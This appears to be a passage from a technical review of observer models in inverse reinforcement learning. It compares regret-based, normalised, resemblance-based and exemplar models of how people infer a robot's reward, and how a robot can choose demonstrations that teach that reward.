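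The usual remedy is to give every reward vector the same length, as Lee and colleagues do. This removes the all-zero reward and its neighbours, but a stronger preference can still beat the truth. With steps and mud as the two features, w = 3 becomes the vector (1, 3) divided by √10, and w = 5 becomes (1, 5) divided by √26. In A, their normalised likelihoods at β = 1 are now 0.54 and 0.62, so the wrong candidate, w = 5, still leads, but by less. Rescaling also changes how much the observer penalises the nearest rival. In the regret form, the likelihood of w = 2 rises from 0.61 when steps have weight 1 to 0.80 when its vector has length one.

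The length of the weight vector also depends on the units. Counting mud in half patches would give the same reward a mud weight of 1.5 and a vector length of 1.8 instead of 3.2, so dividing by that length would leave larger regrets. The description "β = 1 with unit-length weights" is therefore complete only if it includes the units of the features.

Ramachandran and Amir face the same issue when they limit rewards to a size that shrinks as the number of states grows, which their proof of fast sampling requires. They say this is not a real restriction, since the rewards can be multiplied by a constant afterwards without changing the best policy. That is true of the policy, but smaller rewards make the likelihood fall off more gently unless α rises to compensate. In their proof, all the observations together can change the log-likelihood by no more than a fixed amount, however many states there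 are, and sampling is fast partly because the distribution is so flat.

Larian and colleagues require only that the reward have length at most one. This looser constraint is enough because they let β go to infinity, where each demonstration reduces to linear inequalities that a reward satisfies or violates regardless of its length. In that limit the regret form becomes hard elimination. The normalised form also eliminates rewards that violate the inequalities, but it weights each surviving candidate by 1/k, where k is the number of trajectories that tie for best under it.

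### Judging steps or whole routes

A normalised observer needs a set of alternatives, and there are two common choices. Ziebart and colleagues compare whole trajectories. Ramachandran and Amir, *Showing versus Doing*, and Larian and colleagues in their treatment of demonstrations compare the actions available at each step and multiply the results:

P(ξ | θ) = the product over steps t of exp(βQ*(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ exp(βQ*(sₜ, b)) over all actions b

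(Notation varies here. Huang and colleagues write λ for a number that multiplies reward, as β does. In *Showing versus Doing*, λ divides it and is therefore a temperature.)

If the world is deterministic and there is no discounting, the two versions differ only in their normalizing constants. At each step, the robot loses the difference between the best Q* and the Q* of the action it took, and these losses add up to the regret of the whole trajectory. One version divides once, by a sum over all trajectories, and the other divides at every step, by a sum over actions.

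Huang rejects action-level likelihoods because that difference biases them toward trajectories that pass through states with fewer available actions. For example, suppose a robot has to cross an open floor to a point five squares to the right and five squares up, and β is high enough that only the shortest routes matter. There are 252 of them, all equally good, so an observer who compares whole trajectories gives each a probability of 1/252. An observer who compares actions at each step gives a probability of 1/32 to the route that goes all the way right and then up, because the robot has two equally good actions at each of the first five steps and one at each of the rest. A route that alternates between right and up has two equally good actions at each of nine steps, so its probability is 1/512. The first route is 16 times as probable as the second, although both earn the same reward.

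This affects what the observer infers. Suppose the robot goes along the wall, and the observer considers whether it has a preference that makes exactly this route the best. The odds for such a preference over plain efficiency are 252 to 1 for an observer who compares trajectories and 32 to 1 for one who compares actions. If the robot alternates, the odds are 252 to 1 and 512 to 1 respectively.

Comparing actions step by step captures a difference between routes that people seem to care about. In the first experiment of *Showing versus Doing*, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Two L-shaped routes led to one of the goals, but the one that went right first looked for longer like an approach to a different goal. The routes have the same length and endpoint, so their total reward is the same under every candidate reward, and an observer who judges regret over the whole trajectory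 learns the same from both. An action-level observer learns more from the route that turns away from the rival goal early. Of the 59 people in the analysis, those told to show a partner where the reward was chose the more revealing routes 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 times for those told simply to collect it. The experiment measured what demonstrators do, so it is only indirect evidence about observers, but it suggests that people expect observers to interpret their movements as they make them.

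Action-level likelihoods also let the observer update partway through a trajectory, and the normalizing sum covers a handful of actions instead of every possible route. Huang uses them, despite the bias, for robots that fail at a task because of a physical limit. The observer must then judge at each step whether the action made sense and whether the robot could have carried it out.

### Near-duplicate trajectories

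Comparing whole trajectories has its own problem, because many of them are nearly identical. Many of the 252 routes across the floor differ by a single swapped step, and a person probably wouldn't think of them as 252 separate options. Luce's axiom was meant for choices among distinct things, and psychologists and economists have long known that it handles duplicates badly.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with two equally good routes to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more routes are added that are almost the same as the right one, the probability of going left falls to 0.25, even though the left route has not changed.

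Duplicate trajectories change how much an example teaches an observer. In mud example A at β = 1, the detour makes w = 3 more believable than w = 2 by a factor of 1.65. If the robot instead takes one of three nearly identical detours of 2.5 steps, the normalised likelihoods become 0.28 for w = 3 and 0.22 for w = 2, and the factor falls to 1.29. If there is one detour and three nearly identical ways through the mud, the likelihoods become 0.35 and 0.17, and the factor rises to 2.11. Bobu and colleagues call the first effect under-learning, because a demonstration in a crowded part of the space of trajectories counts for too little when its many good neighbours add to the normalising constant. They call the second effect over-learning, because a demonstration in a sparse part counts for too much.

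Their alternative is called LESS, for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections. It divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the density of trajectories around it:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(reward of ξ) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The similarity s between two trajectories falls along a bell curve as their features get further apart, and the curve's width is fitted to a sample of trajectories. Three near-copies together then get roughly the weight of one trajectory, and the factor in the mud example returns to about 1.65.

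To test whether people choose this way, Bobu and colleagues showed online participants routes around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Another 37 people saw the same routes plus two more on the right. The Boltzmann model predicts from the first group's choices that 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicts that 47.5% still would. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. However, 37 people are too few to show that LESS is correct, and the participants favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicts.

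However, LESS isn't a safe default for inference. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference worked better with the model that had generated the demonstrations, so LESS did worse on Boltzmann data. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a mug. Such an arm has too many possible trajectories to add up, so researchers use a sample, and the inferred reward can depend on which trajectories are in it. In a task where the mug had to stay away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model across samples of up to 100 trajectories, but had no advantage at 300. When they combined all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the Boltzmann model. LESS also requires specifying which features make trajectories look alike. It still did better in a simulation where the robot's model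 left out two such features, but if people saw every trajectory as completely different, they would choose almost as the Boltzmann model predicts.

In these experiments, people chose routes and machines interpreted them. Nobody watched a robot and inferred its reward, so whether human observers count near-duplicates remains open. The regret form doesn't depend on the answer, because it compares the shown trajectory only with the best one, and extra copies of either make no difference. It loses some information as a result. If a robot crossed the open floor along the wall on all of a hundred trips, most people would conclude that its reward favors being near walls. Under the regret form, every trip has zero regret both for that reward and for one that favors only efficiency, so the observer never comes to prefer one to the other.

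## The view that observers judge by resemblance

Hard elimination and the Boltzmann model both compare rewards, but an observer might instead compare trajectories. Huang and colleagues model this in the same Bayesian framework. For each candidate reward θ, the observer imagines the best trajectory for θ in the environment and compares it with the one the robot showed. The less alike the two look, the less the observer believes that θ is the robot's reward.

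### Two measures of resemblance

The Euclidean distance is the average gap between the two trajectories over time:

d = (1/T) × Σ ‖sₜ(θ) − sₜ‖

Here sₜ is the robot's state at time t on the shown trajectory, sₜ(θ) is its state at the same time on the imagined one, and T is the number of time steps. In the driving experiments, the state is the car's position on the road, so the distance is the average gap between two cars that set off together, one driving the shown trajectory and the other the imagined one. Huang justifies the measure with psychological research showing that straight-line distance roughly matches how similar two things look to people when they don't perceive the dimensions separately, as with an object's location.

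The strategy distance is cruder. It sorts the possible trajectories in an environment by type of manoeuvre, and is zero between two trajectories of the same type and infinite between two of different types. In 3,536 of the simulated driving scenes, the robot has to merge into a lane that another car occupies, and can either speed up and merge ahead or slow down and merge behind. In another 1,768, it comes up behind a car and either follows or passes it, and in 1,768 more, it is being tailgated and either changes lanes or speeds up. An observer who judges by strategy treats all merges behind the other car as equivalent, however much room the robot leaves.

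### Softness and closeness are separate choices

An observer model has to specify how to measure closeness and what to do with the result. Each of the three measures (regret, Euclidean distance and strategy distance) can go into the exponential, exp(−β × distance), or into the threshold rule, which drops a candidate when the distance exceeds τ. That gives a two-by-three family:

| Measure of closeness | Threshold rule | Exponential rule |
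|---|---|---|
| Regret | Elimination with a tolerance (exact elimination at τ = 0) | The regret form of the Boltzmann model |
| Euclidean distance | Drop θ if its best trajectory is more than τ away on average | Lower belief in θ smoothly as the average gap grows |
| Strategy distance | Drop θ if it would have led to a different manoeuvre | The same model |

The six combinations make only five distinct models, because the strategy distance is always zero or infinite. The exponential is then 1 or 0 for any β, and the threshold rule gives the same two values for any τ. An observer who judges by strategy therefore always eliminates candidates, and can't recover from misreading a manoeuvre. The guarantee for greedy choice depends on each example eliminating a fixed set of candidates, so it applies to three of the five models: the strategy model and the threshold versions of the other two.

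### What changes without regret

In mud example A, the robot would have driven through the mud under w = 0, 1 or 2, so an observer who judges by resemblance imagines the same trajectory for all three and lowers belief in each by the same factor. The Boltzmann observer keeps much more belief in w = 2 than in w = 0. The robot preferred the detour by only half a step, but that doesn't matter to the observer who judges by resemblance, who learns as much from a close choice as from an obvious one, provided the two routes look different.

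The same feature makes the distance jump. The best route goes through the mud at w = 2.49 and around it at w = 2.51. Between these values, the regret of the detour changes by a hundredth of a step, while its distance from the best route drops from the full gap between the two routes to zero.

Judging by resemblance removes one difficulty of the regret form. The distance depends only on a candidate's best trajectory, not on the length of its weight vector, so candidates close to zero lose their advantage. The all-zero reward is still a problem because it gives the observer no particular trajectory to imagine. Any tie causes the same problem. On the open floor with 252 equally short routes, the distance depends on which route the observer pictures.

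### Seeing motion and adding up rewards

The argument for resemblance is that people see a robot's movements but not its reward. To judge regret in the driving task, a passenger would have to add up five features, including squared acceleration, for both the shown trajectory and the best alternative, then subtract one total from the other. It's much easier to notice that the car ended up somewhere unexpected. Huang and colleagues also point out that people, unlike the robot, have no direct access to the exact trajectory or state of the environment. They suggest that people fail to rule out a wrong candidate reward because its best trajectory looks like the shown one, rather than because the shown one would earn nearly as much. In their user study, the Euclidean distance with a threshold led to the best teaching among these models and regret led to the worst, though the differences between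 the distances were only marginally significant.

A weakness of this argument is that the observer must still work out the best trajectory for every candidate reward, which takes the same reward sums. The Euclidean model describes someone who can find the best trajectory exactly but can't tell how much better it is than another. The strategy model requires less of the observer, who only needs to know which manoeuvre each candidate would produce.

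### Two pairs that separate the views

Judging by regret and judging by resemblance often give the same result, since a robot with very different priorities tends to move very differently. The results differ in cases like the following two.

In the first case, the trajectories look alike but differ greatly in reward. The delivery robot's grid now has a charging station, as in one of Narayan's tasks. Two ten-step routes differ only at one corner, where one passes through a square with a charger and a patch of mud, and the other through the clean square diagonally opposite. The robot's true reward gives charging no value, so the robot takes the clean square. Under a rival reward that values charging at 20 steps and puts the mud penalty at 3, the robot would have gone through the charger, so the regret of the clean route is 17. The routes are 1.41 squares apart at one moment out of ten, an average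 gap of 0.14.

In the second example, the trajectories look different but earn nearly the same reward. The robot must go around a lake. The northern route takes 40 steps and crosses one patch of mud, while the southern route takes 42.5 steps and crosses none. With w = 3 the robot goes south. With the rival w = 2 it would go north, and the regret is half a step, as in example A. Suppose the routes are 10 squares apart on average.

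The last three columns show how much weight the rival keeps after one showing, relative to the true reward, with β = 1 per step of reward or per square of distance:

| Pair | Regret | Average gap | Judged by regret | Judged by Euclidean distance | Judged by strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner with a charger | 17 | 0.14 | 0.00000004 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Round the lake | 0.5 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.00005 | 0 |

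The two observers' β scales aren't comparable, but changing either β can't change which pair teaches that observer more. The corner always teaches the Boltzmann observer more, and the lake always teaches the observer who judges by resemblance more. An exact eliminator rules out both rivals. After the corner, the observer who judges by resemblance still thinks the robot may value charging highly and wouldn't be surprised if it later went far out of its way to find a charger, but the Boltzmann observer would be very surprised. After the lake, the Boltzmann observer still finds w = 2 plausible, while the other observer is almost certain that it is wrong.

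Regret seems more intuitive in the first case, because a person who watches a robot step around a charger would probably notice the charger, while the Euclidean distance treats its square like any other. For driving, Huang and colleagues argue that the strategy distance is too coarse because two merges behind another car can leave very different impressions if one comes much closer to it. That example also counts against the Euclidean distance, since a slightly narrower gap for a second or two barely changes the average.

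### What the distances need

A robot designer who uses the Euclidean distance must first decide what the state contains. Position was enough for the driving task, but a robot arm could be described by its joint angles or its hand's location, and two motions can be close in one description and far apart in the other. Huang and colleagues note that the designer may also need to rescale the dimensions if their ranges differ. Otherwise a speed in kilometres per hour could outweigh a sideways position in metres.

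The two trajectories must also line up in time. Suppose two robots follow the same route at the same pace, but one starts a step later. It stays one square behind, so the average gap is about one square, seven times the gap at the corner, even though most people would say the robots did the same thing. For trajectories of different lengths, Huang suggests dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the timing of one trajectory to fit the other. Warping would fix the late start, but it would also erase differences that matter. A car that brakes late and hard passes through the same positions as one that brakes gently in the same lane, so the two look almost identical after warping. The driving trajectories all had the same length, so Huang did not have to align them.

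The strategy distance requires a definition of each manoeuvre. Huang wrote the rules for the driving scenes by hand and suggests two automatic alternatives. One groups trajectories with similar feature totals, and the other groups trajectories that can be bent into each other without crossing an obstacle. The number of groups has much the same effect as the tolerance τ. With a single group the observer never learns anything, and if every trajectory is its own group, the observer becomes an exact eliminator wherever each candidate has a unique best trajectory.

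### Expecting the same manoeuvre again

All five models assume that the observer infers a reward and predicts from it. A more radical possibility is that people skip the reward, recall the most similar situation they have seen, and expect the robot to do the same again. Psychologists call this exemplar-based reasoning and have used it to explain how people sort objects into categories. Huang turned to it after finding that participants predicted the car's behaviour poorly when the examples had left out the manoeuvre in question. The observer's prediction for a new environment E, after examples ξ₁ to ξₙ in environments E₁ to Eₙ, is

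P(ξ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ Σ g_E(E, Eᵢ) × g_T(ξ, ξᵢ)

where g_E measures how similar two environments are and g_T how similar two trajectories are. Each remembered example votes for trajectories like its own, and its vote counts for more if it happened in a similar situation.

In the driving version, g_E is 1 for two scenes of the same class, such as merging, and 0 otherwise. g_T is 0 for trajectories with different manoeuvres and the Euclidean distance between them if the manoeuvre is the same. Taken literally, this gives more weight to trajectories that are less alike, and an exact copy of a remembered trajectory would get no weight. Huang describes the opposite intention, which a similarity that falls with distance would fit better.

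Suppose g_T is 1 when two scenes involve the same manoeuvre and 0 otherwise. After seeing the robot merge behind another car twice and ahead once, the observer expects it to merge behind in two thirds of new merging scenes, however much space there is ahead. An observer who had inferred the reward would take that space into account. If the new scene involves a tailgater, every vote is zero and the exemplar observer has no prediction.

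Huang's hybrid model combines the two kinds of reasoning by taking the smaller prediction for each trajectory:

P(ξ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ min( average of P(ξ | θ) over the observer's belief in θ, Σ g_E(E, Eᵢ) × g_T(ξ, ξᵢ) )

A trajectory is likely only if both lines of reasoning support it. Suppose the robot has shown only merges behind, and a new merging scene offers four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | From the inferred reward | From the examples | Smaller of the two | Rescaled |
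|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, early | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ahead, late | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind, wide gap | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Behind, narrow gap | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The observer expects the robot to merge behind, although merging ahead has a 70% probability under the inferred reward. The reward still determines which gap the observer expects. This hybrid model matched participants' ratings better than either of its parts did alone.

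However, the formula has a scaling problem, because its first part is an average of probabilities and its second is a sum of votes, which grows with the number of examples. After many similar examples the second part is nearly always larger, so the minimum is just the prediction from the reward, except for manoeuvres the robot has never shown, which the examples rule out. Dividing the votes by their total, as in the table, avoids this. Huang and colleagues also mention a hierarchical alternative, in which people first decide which manoeuvre the robot will choose and then pick the likeliest trajectory of that type.

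### Copying, scripts and rewards

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, apply the same idea to single actions. Their observer predicts what an agent will do in a new state from what it did in similar states. The formula is again an exponential, but the quantity in the exponent is disagreement between similar states:

p ∝ exp(−β × ½ Σ v(s, s′) × (a − a′)²)

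The sum runs over pairs of states, v is their similarity, and a is 1 if the agent takes a given action in state s and 0 if it doesn't. The score for an action in an unseen state is therefore the average of its scores in all the other states, weighted by similarity, and the formula has no reward term.

Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions and to describe how they did it. In a simulated HIV treatment task, where the agent chose drugs using six disguised blood measurements, 78% described matching new cases to similar ones, and only one person described anything like inferring a goal. In a grid task, 15% described copying and 27% described inferring goals or rewards, while the other answers were too vague to classify. The participants also disagreed about what counts as similar, so no single state representation would fit all of them. In the HIV task, some compared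 the heights of the bars on a chart and others compared its overall shape. In the grid task, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only the colours of the squares mattered.

Research on teaching has nonetheless typically kept the assumption that the student infers rewards, according to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025). In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a third possibility, that people often treat others as following a script. Someone who sees a pedestrian step onto a crossing can predict what happens next without knowing where the pedestrian is going. Their method uses a language model to write many short programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, then weights them using Bayes' rule. Each program gives probability 1 − ε to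 the action it predicts and shares ε equally among the others, so every wrong action counts the same, however bad it would have been.

Unlike a remembered example, a script can be run in a new place. Jha and colleagues gave their method 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour, moved the agent to a different environment, and had the method predict the next ten actions without updating its beliefs. The method was less accurate than in the original environment but still beat methods that imitate actions or infer goals. It also predicted people's next actions about as accurately as human observers did. This doesn't show that the observers were using scripts, which Jha and colleagues say still needs testing. The observers were better at predicting goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and the method was better at predicting some repetitive patterns.

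Narayan's recent evidence again suggests that observers reason about rewards. Learners who reasoned mainly from features and costs generally predicted the robot's routes better than the others, both immediately after the lesson and a day or so later. However, too few learners mainly copied for a useful comparison, and people who are good at the task may be more inclined to reason about costs. Narayan's tasks were also small grids, where a person can count the steps on each route. Lage and colleagues found the most copying in the HIV task, where people had no easy way to work out what a treatment would lead to.

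## How the temperature changes which examples are chosen

A Boltzmann observer becomes a little less confident in every rival reward after each example, so a robot that wants the observer to believe in θ* has to decide which rivals its examples should target. The best choice depends on the rationality coefficient β. With the same two mud scenes and the same four candidates, the robot should show B to an observer with a low β and A to one with a high β.

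### The selection rule

Start with the regret form. Call the regret of the shown trajectory under a rival that rival's margin, and let M(θ) be the total of a rival's margins over all the examples in a lesson. Bayes' rule leaves the rival with weight P(θ) × exp(−β M(θ)). The true reward has no regret in any example, so it keeps the weight P(θ*) it started with. After rescaling, the observer's belief in it is

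P(θ* | lesson) = P(θ*) / [ P(θ*) + Σ P(θ) exp(−β M(θ)) ], with the sum running over the rivals

Only the sum, which is the rivals' remaining weight, depends on the examples. The robot maximises belief in θ* by choosing the lesson that makes this sum as small as possible.

The effect of a margin depends on its size relative to the temperature 1/β. A margin equal to the temperature leaves a rival with 37% of its weight, a margin of three times the temperature leaves 5%, and a margin of a tenth of the temperature leaves 90%. Margins far below the temperature are therefore nearly useless, and so is extra margin against a rival that has already lost almost all its weight. A good example has a margin of a few times the temperature against as many plausible rivals as possible.

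### From a tolerant observer to an exact one

When β is close to zero, exp(−βM) is close to 1 − βM, and the belief becomes approximately

P(θ* | lesson) ≈ P(θ*) × [1 + β × Σ P(θ) M(θ)]

The robot should then choose the example with the largest average margin, weighting each rival by its prior. In the mud example, counting the true reward's margin as zero, the margins average 1.125 steps for A and 2 for B, so the robot shows B. Most of B's advantage comes from its six-step margin against w = 0, the hypothesis that mud carries no penalty. Averaging lets this large margin make up for B giving the observer no reason to doubt w = 2.

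When β is very large, a rival with a positive margin loses nearly all its weight, and a rival with zero margin keeps all of it. The robot should therefore first leave as little prior weight as possible on zero-margin rivals, as it would for an observer who eliminates candidates. If two lessons leave the same rivals with zero margin, the robot should choose the one whose smallest positive margin is larger, because the rival with that margin contributes the largest of the shrinking terms. Hard elimination has no second step, because any positive margin, however small, already eliminates a rival.

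The table gives the belief in w = 3 after one example, starting from 0.25. Scene C is new and has four patches of mud, like B, and a detour of 10 steps. A robot with w = 3 still takes the detour, since the penalty for crossing the mud would be 12.

| Scene | Margins under w = 0, 1, 2 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one patch, 2.5-step detour | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.523 | 0.993 |
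| B: four patches, 6-step detour | 6, 2, 0 | 0.297 | 0.468 | 0.500 |
| C: four patches, 10-step detour | 10, 6, 2 | 0.366 | 0.879 | 1.000 |

The choice between A and B switches at β ≈ 0.655, a temperature of about 1.5 steps. B can't raise the belief above 0.5 no matter how high β is, because w = 2 predicts the same detour.

Scene C is better than both A and B at every temperature. A scene can be described by its number of patches, k, and its break-even penalty, t, which is the detour's length divided by k. A rival that sets the penalty w below t has a margin of k × (t − w), and any other rival has none. An exact eliminator's rating depends only on t, because t determines which candidates survive, so it rates A and C equally at t = 2.5. A soft observer's rating also depends on k, because a larger k widens the margins. The trade-off between A and B exists only because the scene with the better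 t has the smaller k, and a robot that can find a scene with both a good t and a large k should use it.

That conclusion relies on the observer noticing absolute differences in reward. In A the observer compares 2.5 steps with a cost of 2 under the nearest rival, and in C it compares 10 with 8, which is the same ratio. If people judge these quantities by ratio, as they do with many physical magnitudes, C would be no easier to read than A, and the regret form would overrate C.

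The temperature also determines how much the choice of examples matters. Huang and colleagues simulated a learner for each of their observer models and taught every learner with the lessons designed for each model, plus one random lesson. All the lessons, including the random one, worked equally well for the exact-inference learner, but the random lesson was very uninformative for every other learner. If people made exact inferences, a self-driving car could teach them with almost any handful of scenes.

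### When the robot's own margin counts

The regret form ignores how close the choice was for the robot itself. The normalised form doesn't, because its constant N(θ*) is large when the robot nearly chose something else, as it did in A but not in B. Here is the same comparison in the normalised form:

| β | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.499 |

B is now slightly better than A at β = 1, where A was clearly better under the regret form, and the β above which A is better rises to about 1.02. B's lead at low β is also wider. The comparison there depends on how much further the shown trajectory's reward exceeds the average over all trajectories under the true reward than under the candidates in general. This difference is 3 steps for B and 0.75 for A, a ratio of four, whereas the average margins in the regret form differ by a factor of 1.8.

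The margin under the true weight, w = 3, matters more once the observer also considers stronger preferences. Suppose the candidates also include w = 5, β is 5, and the robot chooses between A and a variant with a 2.9-step detour. The regret form chooses the variant, which gives a belief of 0.497 in the true weight against 0.480 for A, because lengthening the detour increases the margin of every rival with a lower w. The normalised form chooses A, by 0.462 to 0.381. A Boltzmann robot with w = 3 would take the 2.9-step detour only 62% of the time, while one with w = 5 would take it almost always, so seeing the detour is evidence for w = 5.

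Exact elimination favours scenes where the robot's choice is nearly a tie, which people may misread. Softening the update in the regret form only partly solves this. The robot no longer relies on tiny margins to rule out rival rewards, but it may still show a choice that barely beats the alternatives under its own reward. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the observer thinks the robot sometimes makes mistakes.

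### Showing the same example again

In the regret form, showing an example n times has the same effect as multiplying β by n. In the normalised form this is only roughly true. Ten showings of A at β = 0.1 give a belief of 0.46, while one showing at β = 1 gives 0.49. For an observer who eliminates candidates, a second showing adds nothing, because the first has already removed every rival that the example rules out.

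The best example therefore depends on the length of the lesson as well as on the temperature. If the observer has β = 0.1 and the robot can only show one scene repeatedly, the robot should choose B for up to six showings and A for seven or more, because seven showings raise the effective β to 0.7, above the value where A becomes the better choice. Showing scene C once is equivalent to showing A four times.

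At a very high temperature (a very low β), the robot does best by repeating one example. As long as the rivals' weights have barely moved, the gains from successive examples add up, so the scene with the largest average margin is the best choice each time. Variety helps only once some rivals have lost so much weight that more margin against them adds little. The model therefore predicts that a passenger learns most from watching one dramatic merge again and again. Few people would teach that way, and the prediction depends on the doubtful assumption that the observer's mistakes are independent from one showing to the next.

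### Choosing one example at a time

For the regret form, the greedy search uses a table that lists the regret of the robot's trajectory in every scene under every candidate. In the driving task, this table has about 21 million entries. To add an example, the robot tries each scene separately, multiplying every candidate's weight by exp(−β × regret). It then chooses the scene that results in the highest belief in θ* and keeps the new weights for the next search step.

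Filling the table takes the most computation, because it requires planning a best trajectory for every candidate in every scene, but the table doesn't depend on β. Huang computed the trajectories and distances in advance. The search then took less than a minute for each observer model, including trying different values of β or τ.

The search covers the full pool of scenes every time, so it can choose the same scene more than once. In the mud example with only A and B available and β = 0.1, it chooses B four times and then A six times. The early examples reduce the weight on the extreme rivals, w = 0 and w = 1, until most of the remaining weight is on w = 2, and only A has a margin against w = 2. The examples therefore go from obvious to subtle, although the rule does not specify an order of difficulty. At β = 1, the algorithm chooses A every time.

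Greedy choice is nearly optimal here. Its ten examples bring the belief to 0.514, while the best ten, nine showings of A and one of B, bring it to 0.524.

The stopping rule works differently for soft and exact observers. Further examples teach an exact observer nothing once the remaining rivals all predict the same behaviour, which happened after one example in the driving task. For a soft observer in the regret form, any example with a margin against any rival raises the belief at least slightly, however many times the observer has seen it. With exact arithmetic, the search would therefore stop before the limit of ten examples only if no scene in the pool had a margin against any rival. In the driving experiments no model showed more than eight examples, so repeats or rounding probably shortened the lessons.

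### A guarantee for soft observers

The argument that greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible score counted eliminated candidates, so it seemed to exclude an observer who never eliminates any. But it still works if one counts lost weight instead of lost candidates. Define the score of a lesson S as the weight that the rivals have lost:

F(S) = Σ P(θ) × [1 − exp(−β M(θ))], with the sum running over the rivals

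The belief in θ* is P(θ*) / (1 − F(S)), so it rises exactly when F rises, and the greedy algorithm picks the same examples whichever of the two it maximises. If the robot adds an example whose margin under θ is m(θ), the score goes up by

Σ P(θ) × exp(−β M(θ)) × [1 − exp(−β m(θ))]

No term in this sum is negative, so F never decreases. The only factor that depends on the earlier examples is exp(−β M(θ)), which can only shrink as examples are added. F is therefore submodular, and it starts at zero, so the guarantee applies for any prior. The proof only requires regret to be zero under θ* and never negative, so it also covers the observer who weighs rewards by Euclidean distance. The guarantee holds for all five of Huang and colleagues' models, not only the three that eliminate candidates.

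As with elimination, removing 63% of the rivals' weight can still leave very little belief in the true reward, but a longer lesson quickly raises it. If the best lesson of k examples would remove almost all the rivals' weight, then at any stage those k examples together would remove nearly all the weight that remains. At least one of them would therefore remove about a k-th of it, and the greedy choice removes at least as much. After 7k greedy examples, less than a thousandth of the rivals' weight is left. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, that guarantees a belief of at least 0.52 in the true reward.

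The proof fails for the normalised form because an accurate example can make a wrong value of w more believable relative to the true one. Suppose the observer considers w = 2, 3 and 5 equally likely, at β = 1. Showing A lowers the belief in w = 3 from 0.333 to 0.323, since the detour favours w = 5 by more than it counts against w = 2. If the robot first shows the scene with the four-step detour, where it drives through the mud, the belief in w = 3 rises to 0.389, and adding A then raises it to 0.439. Adding an example can therefore lower the score, and the score does not have diminishing returns. A greedy robot that had only A available would stop before showing anything.

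*Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014) addresses a related problem in teaching people to sort items into categories. It aims to reduce the learner's expected error, which weights each wrong hypothesis by how often it disagrees with the correct one. Finding the best lesson is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The paper instead scores lessons using the learner's belief before its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. This substitute score is submodular, and a greedy algorithm called STRICT maximises it. Without noise, the score is the total weight of the hypotheses that the examples rule out, as in classical teaching.

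In the regret form, skipping the rescaling doesn't change how lessons are ranked if every rival counts equally, because the true reward's weight never changes. In the normalised form, skipping it can mislead. On the open floor with 252 equally short routes, any one route has a probability of 1/252 under every reward that favours efficiency. Showing one would cut the unnormalised weight of rivals that share this preference by more than 99%, which looks like excellent teaching. But the true reward would lose just as much, so the observer would learn nothing.

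Weighting rival values of w by their errors is worth adopting. Huang and colleagues treat all rivals alike, so an observer who settles on w = 2 counts as just as wrong as one who thinks mud carries no penalty. Suppose the robot instead minimises the observer's average error about w. At β = 1 in the regret form, that error falls from 1.5 before the example to 0.68 after A and 0.60 after B, so the robot should show B, even though A gives the true w a higher probability. With this objective, the robot switches from B to A at β ≈ 1.26 instead of 0.655. A robot that only needs people to be roughly right should therefore keep using dramatic examples up to a higher β.

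### What the list of candidates leaves out

The robot can't choose an example to rule out a rival that isn't on its list. In the driving task, the list has 1,000 random candidates, which cover the five-dimensional space of weights sparsely. Spread evenly, they would amount to about four values per weight.

The temperature determines which sampled candidates most affect the choice. At high β the choice depends mostly on the smallest margin, which usually belongs to a candidate close to θ*. Chance determines which close candidates are in the sample, so a second random sample could lead to a different lesson. At low β the choice depends mostly on the average margin, and far-fetched candidates affect that average most. Adding a robot that enjoys mud (w = −5) to the four candidates gives B a margin of 26 and A a margin of 7.5, which raises B's average margin from 1.8 to 2.8 times A's. At β = 1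 the same candidate makes almost no difference, because either example leaves it with less than a thousandth of its weight.

The value of β at which the choice switches from B to A also depends on how finely the candidate penalties are spaced. The switch comes at 0.655 when the observer considers penalties of 0, 1, 2 and 3, but at β ≈ 0.44 when it considers every tenth from 0 to 3. The finer list includes many rivals between 1.5 and 2.5, and only A has a margin against them. A value of β that suits one list may therefore suit another less well, and a belief of 0.5 in one of four candidates means something quite different from a belief of 0.5 in one of a thousand.

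One remedy is to check the finished set of examples against a fresh sample of rival weights. Another is to replace the list of rivals with inequalities over the whole space of weights, as SCOT does, but this discards the margins that distinguish a soft observer from an exact one.

### Teaching a learner who holds one guess

*Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) avoids the list by assuming the learner has a single current guess, θₜ, instead of a spread of beliefs. The learner uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. After each demonstration, it compares the demonstration's features with those its own policy would produce on average, and moves its guess a small step in the direction of the difference. If its policy would cross a lot of mud and the demonstration crosses none, it increases the mud penalty.

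The teacher scores each demonstration by its difficulty, defined as 1 divided by the probability that an agent would act that way. It computes one score for the learner's present policy and another for its own, and shows the demonstration with the highest ratio:

learner's difficulty / teacher's difficulty = P(ξ | θ*) / P(ξ | θₜ)

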